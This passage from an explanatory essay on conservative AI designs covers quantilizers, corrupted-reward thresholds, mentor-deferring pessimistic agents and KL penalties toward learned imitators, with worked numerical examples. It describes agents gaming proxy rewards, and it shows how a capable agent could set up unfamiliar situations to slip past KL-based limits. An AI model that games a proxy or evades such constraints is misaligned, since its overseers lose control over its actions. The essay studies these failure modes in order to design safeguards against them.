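A smaller q raises the average proxy score but weakens the limit on the error. The table shows the resulting guarantee when V is normally distributed under the base distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and never understates U:

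| q | Average V | Guaranteed U if k = 0.001 | Guaranteed U if k = 0.01 | Guaranteed U if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.001 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.74 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.57 | 1.67 | −7.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 2.37 | −6.6 | −97 |

A designer who knows k can pick the row with the best guarantee. A designer who believes k is 0.001 when it is 0.1 will pick q = 0.01 and could get −7.3, which is far worse than imitation. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk. It cautions that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

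Armstrong makes a similar complaint in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*. He thinks designers can predict how a quantilizer will behave near the extremes, where it either maximises the proxy V or acts like its base distribution, but not in between. In one possible world, the true utility U might collapse as soon as q falls below a certain value. In another, q might have to be lower than that before the agent achieves much. No single setting of q is good in both worlds, and the designer can't work out how U varies with q in either one without a full definition of U.

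Armstrong raises the same objection to agents that rely on pessimism. He asks what a cautious agent should do if it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The answer depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

A commenter suggested that a critical value of q should show up as a large gap in the scores used to rank the actions. Sometimes it would, as when cut wire scores 5,000 and an ordinary day scores 1,000. But those are proxy scores, so a real improvement in making nails could produce the same gap.

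In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) model an agent that sees the wrong reward in some situations, and derive a reward threshold from an assumed number of these faulty situations. If n of N situations are faulty and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent picks at random among situations with an observed reward of at least 1 − √(n/N).

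Suppose 100 of 10,000 situations are faulty and the observed rewards are spread evenly. The threshold is then 0.9, and 1,000 situations pass. At most 100 of these are faulty, so the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But if the designer thought only one situation was faulty, the threshold would be 0.99. Only 100 situations would pass, and all could be faulty and worth nothing. The bound can also be much weaker in environments where no policy can spend most of its time in high-reward situations.

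### Deriving q from measured error

In 2023 Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, proposed setting q from a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases like those it was trained on. The designer checks the proxy against known true values for actions drawn from the base distribution, calculates an upper limit on k, and chooses the policy with the best guarantee.

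If the limit is on the average absolute error, the best policy is always a quantilizer. Gillen prefers to give the agent a probability distribution over utility functions and to limit how improbable the true utility function can be under that distribution, on average over ordinary policies. Under this limit, the best policy sometimes also leaves out the very highest scores, where the estimates are too noisy.

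Under this proposal, the designer needs to know only the average error on trusted behaviour, which is easier to find than the error at the action an optimiser will choose. Estimating that average from a sample requires observing the true utility of the sampled actions, so the agent can't do it from V alone.

The sample must also be large. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1, and the designer finds none in 3,000 checks. The designer can then be 95 per cent confident that k is at most about 0.001, which gives a bound of 0.1 at q = 0.01. At q = 0.0001, the bound is 10, which is useless because no error can exceed 1.

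Without an upper limit on the size of an error, no number of checks is enough, because a sample can miss the rare, very large errors that dominate the average. Gillen rules out such errors by assuming that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. But if that scale includes a catastrophe a million times worse than the loss of a day's output, ordinary days differ by only about a millionth of the scale. The designer would then need to know k far more precisely than 3,000 checks allow.

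### Experiments with quantilizers

The *Quantilization* reference page on the forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey tested a simple version in three simulated tasks. People first demonstrated each task. Carey then kept the fraction q of demonstrations with the highest proxy scores and trained a network to imitate them.

- In Mountain Car, the true goal was to get a car out of a valley quickly, and the proxy was how far to the right it was. There were 901 demonstrations.
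- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to stay upright and move forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the score in the game. The true utility subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and earns points. There were 380 demonstrations.

Agents trained to maximise the proxy scored well on it in all three tasks but poorly on the true utility, where the quantilizers beat them. Imitating all the demonstrations is a fairer baseline, and quantilizing clearly improved on it only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although the paper's abstract reports that they outperformed the baselines.

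Video Pinball was also the only task in which the theory offered a guarantee, because the proxy could understate the true utility in all the others. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, so they could only approximate the policy that the theory describes. The top 1 per cent of 380 games is about four, which is very few for a network to learn from.

A writer for Forethought's newsletter, replying to a reader, said that how to actually train a quantilizer is an open problem.

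### Deferring to a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an idealised agent that can hand control to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent considers many models of the world, each predicting its observations and rewards. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a set level, such as 99.9 per cent. It judges each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of the selected models predicts. A higher level brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

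Suppose nobody in the factory has ever cut wire. One model predicts that cutting wire will earn a reward of 5,000 a day. Another matches it on everything observed so far but predicts zero reward forever after the first cut, so the data can't be used to tell which is right. If the agent keeps both models, the worst case for cutting wire is zero reward, so it continues to make nails.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, not cause events that have never happened before. The designer doesn't have to list these events or say which of them would be bad. Such an agent has little reason to explore, so it learns from the mentor instead. They also prove that the value of its policy is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

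Value here means expected reward, which is V. The agent never estimates how far V is from U. The designer is protected because the agent avoids unprecedented events, so the protection depends on what the mentor has already done. If the mentor once cuts wire, that event is no longer unprecedented. The agent would also avoid an unprecedented success, such as a much better way of making nails, until the mentor tried it.

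The proofs assume realizability, here for models of the world, so Demski's doubts about that assumption apply to this agent too. Running the agent exactly also requires far more computation than any real computer can provide.

### Closeness to a learned imitator

The probabilities of trusted behaviour are usually not written down, so developers train a model to imitate people and use it as the reference policy, as RLHF does with its base model. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers a quantilizer built on such a model and finds little advantage in it, because whatever makes it more powerful than the model also makes it more dangerous. Jermyn also thinks quantilizing needs a lot of computation for what it adds.

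The bound now limits the agent's expected harm to 1/q times the imitator's, not the person's. If the staff never cut wire but the imitator gives cutting it a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cut wire 10 per cent of the time. This could happen even if the designer had watched the staff for years and correctly concluded that they would never do it.

A KL penalty has the same weakness. Suppose the imitator copies the staff's behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time and cuts wire otherwise. It is a good imitator by the usual measure, because the KL divergence from the staff to the imitator is about 0.001. A policy that cuts wire 1 per cent of the time has a divergence of only about 0.014 from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the staff, who never cut wire.

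*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that this becomes serious when the agent is very capable and the imitator is a Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor averages over many hypotheses about how the person behaves. In a situation the person has never faced, the data can't exclude the hypothesis that they would do something strange from then on. If the predictor gives this hypothesis probability w, an agent can follow it forever with a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most log(1/w).

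If w is one in a million, the total divergence is at most 13.8, however long the agent acts. A designer who allows a divergence of 0.01 per decision has allowed a total of 100 over 10,000 decisions, which is more than enough for this behaviour. Simple behaviour diverges especially little, because a predictor that favours simple hypotheses gives it a higher w. An agent could also bring about the unfamiliar situation itself, perhaps by doing something odd but harmless that nobody has tried.

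Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this, again defining simplicity as having a short program. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though they consider current systems too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

More data about the person would lower w only for behaviour that the data could have revealed. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a different imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it. The probability left over is the probability that it asks the person for help. In the factory, one leading hypothesis that the staff never cut wire would set the probability of cutting wire to zero, and any policy that cut wire would have an infinite KL divergence. This works only if a correct hypothesis about the staff is among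 the leading ones and someone is there to answer the imitator's requests.
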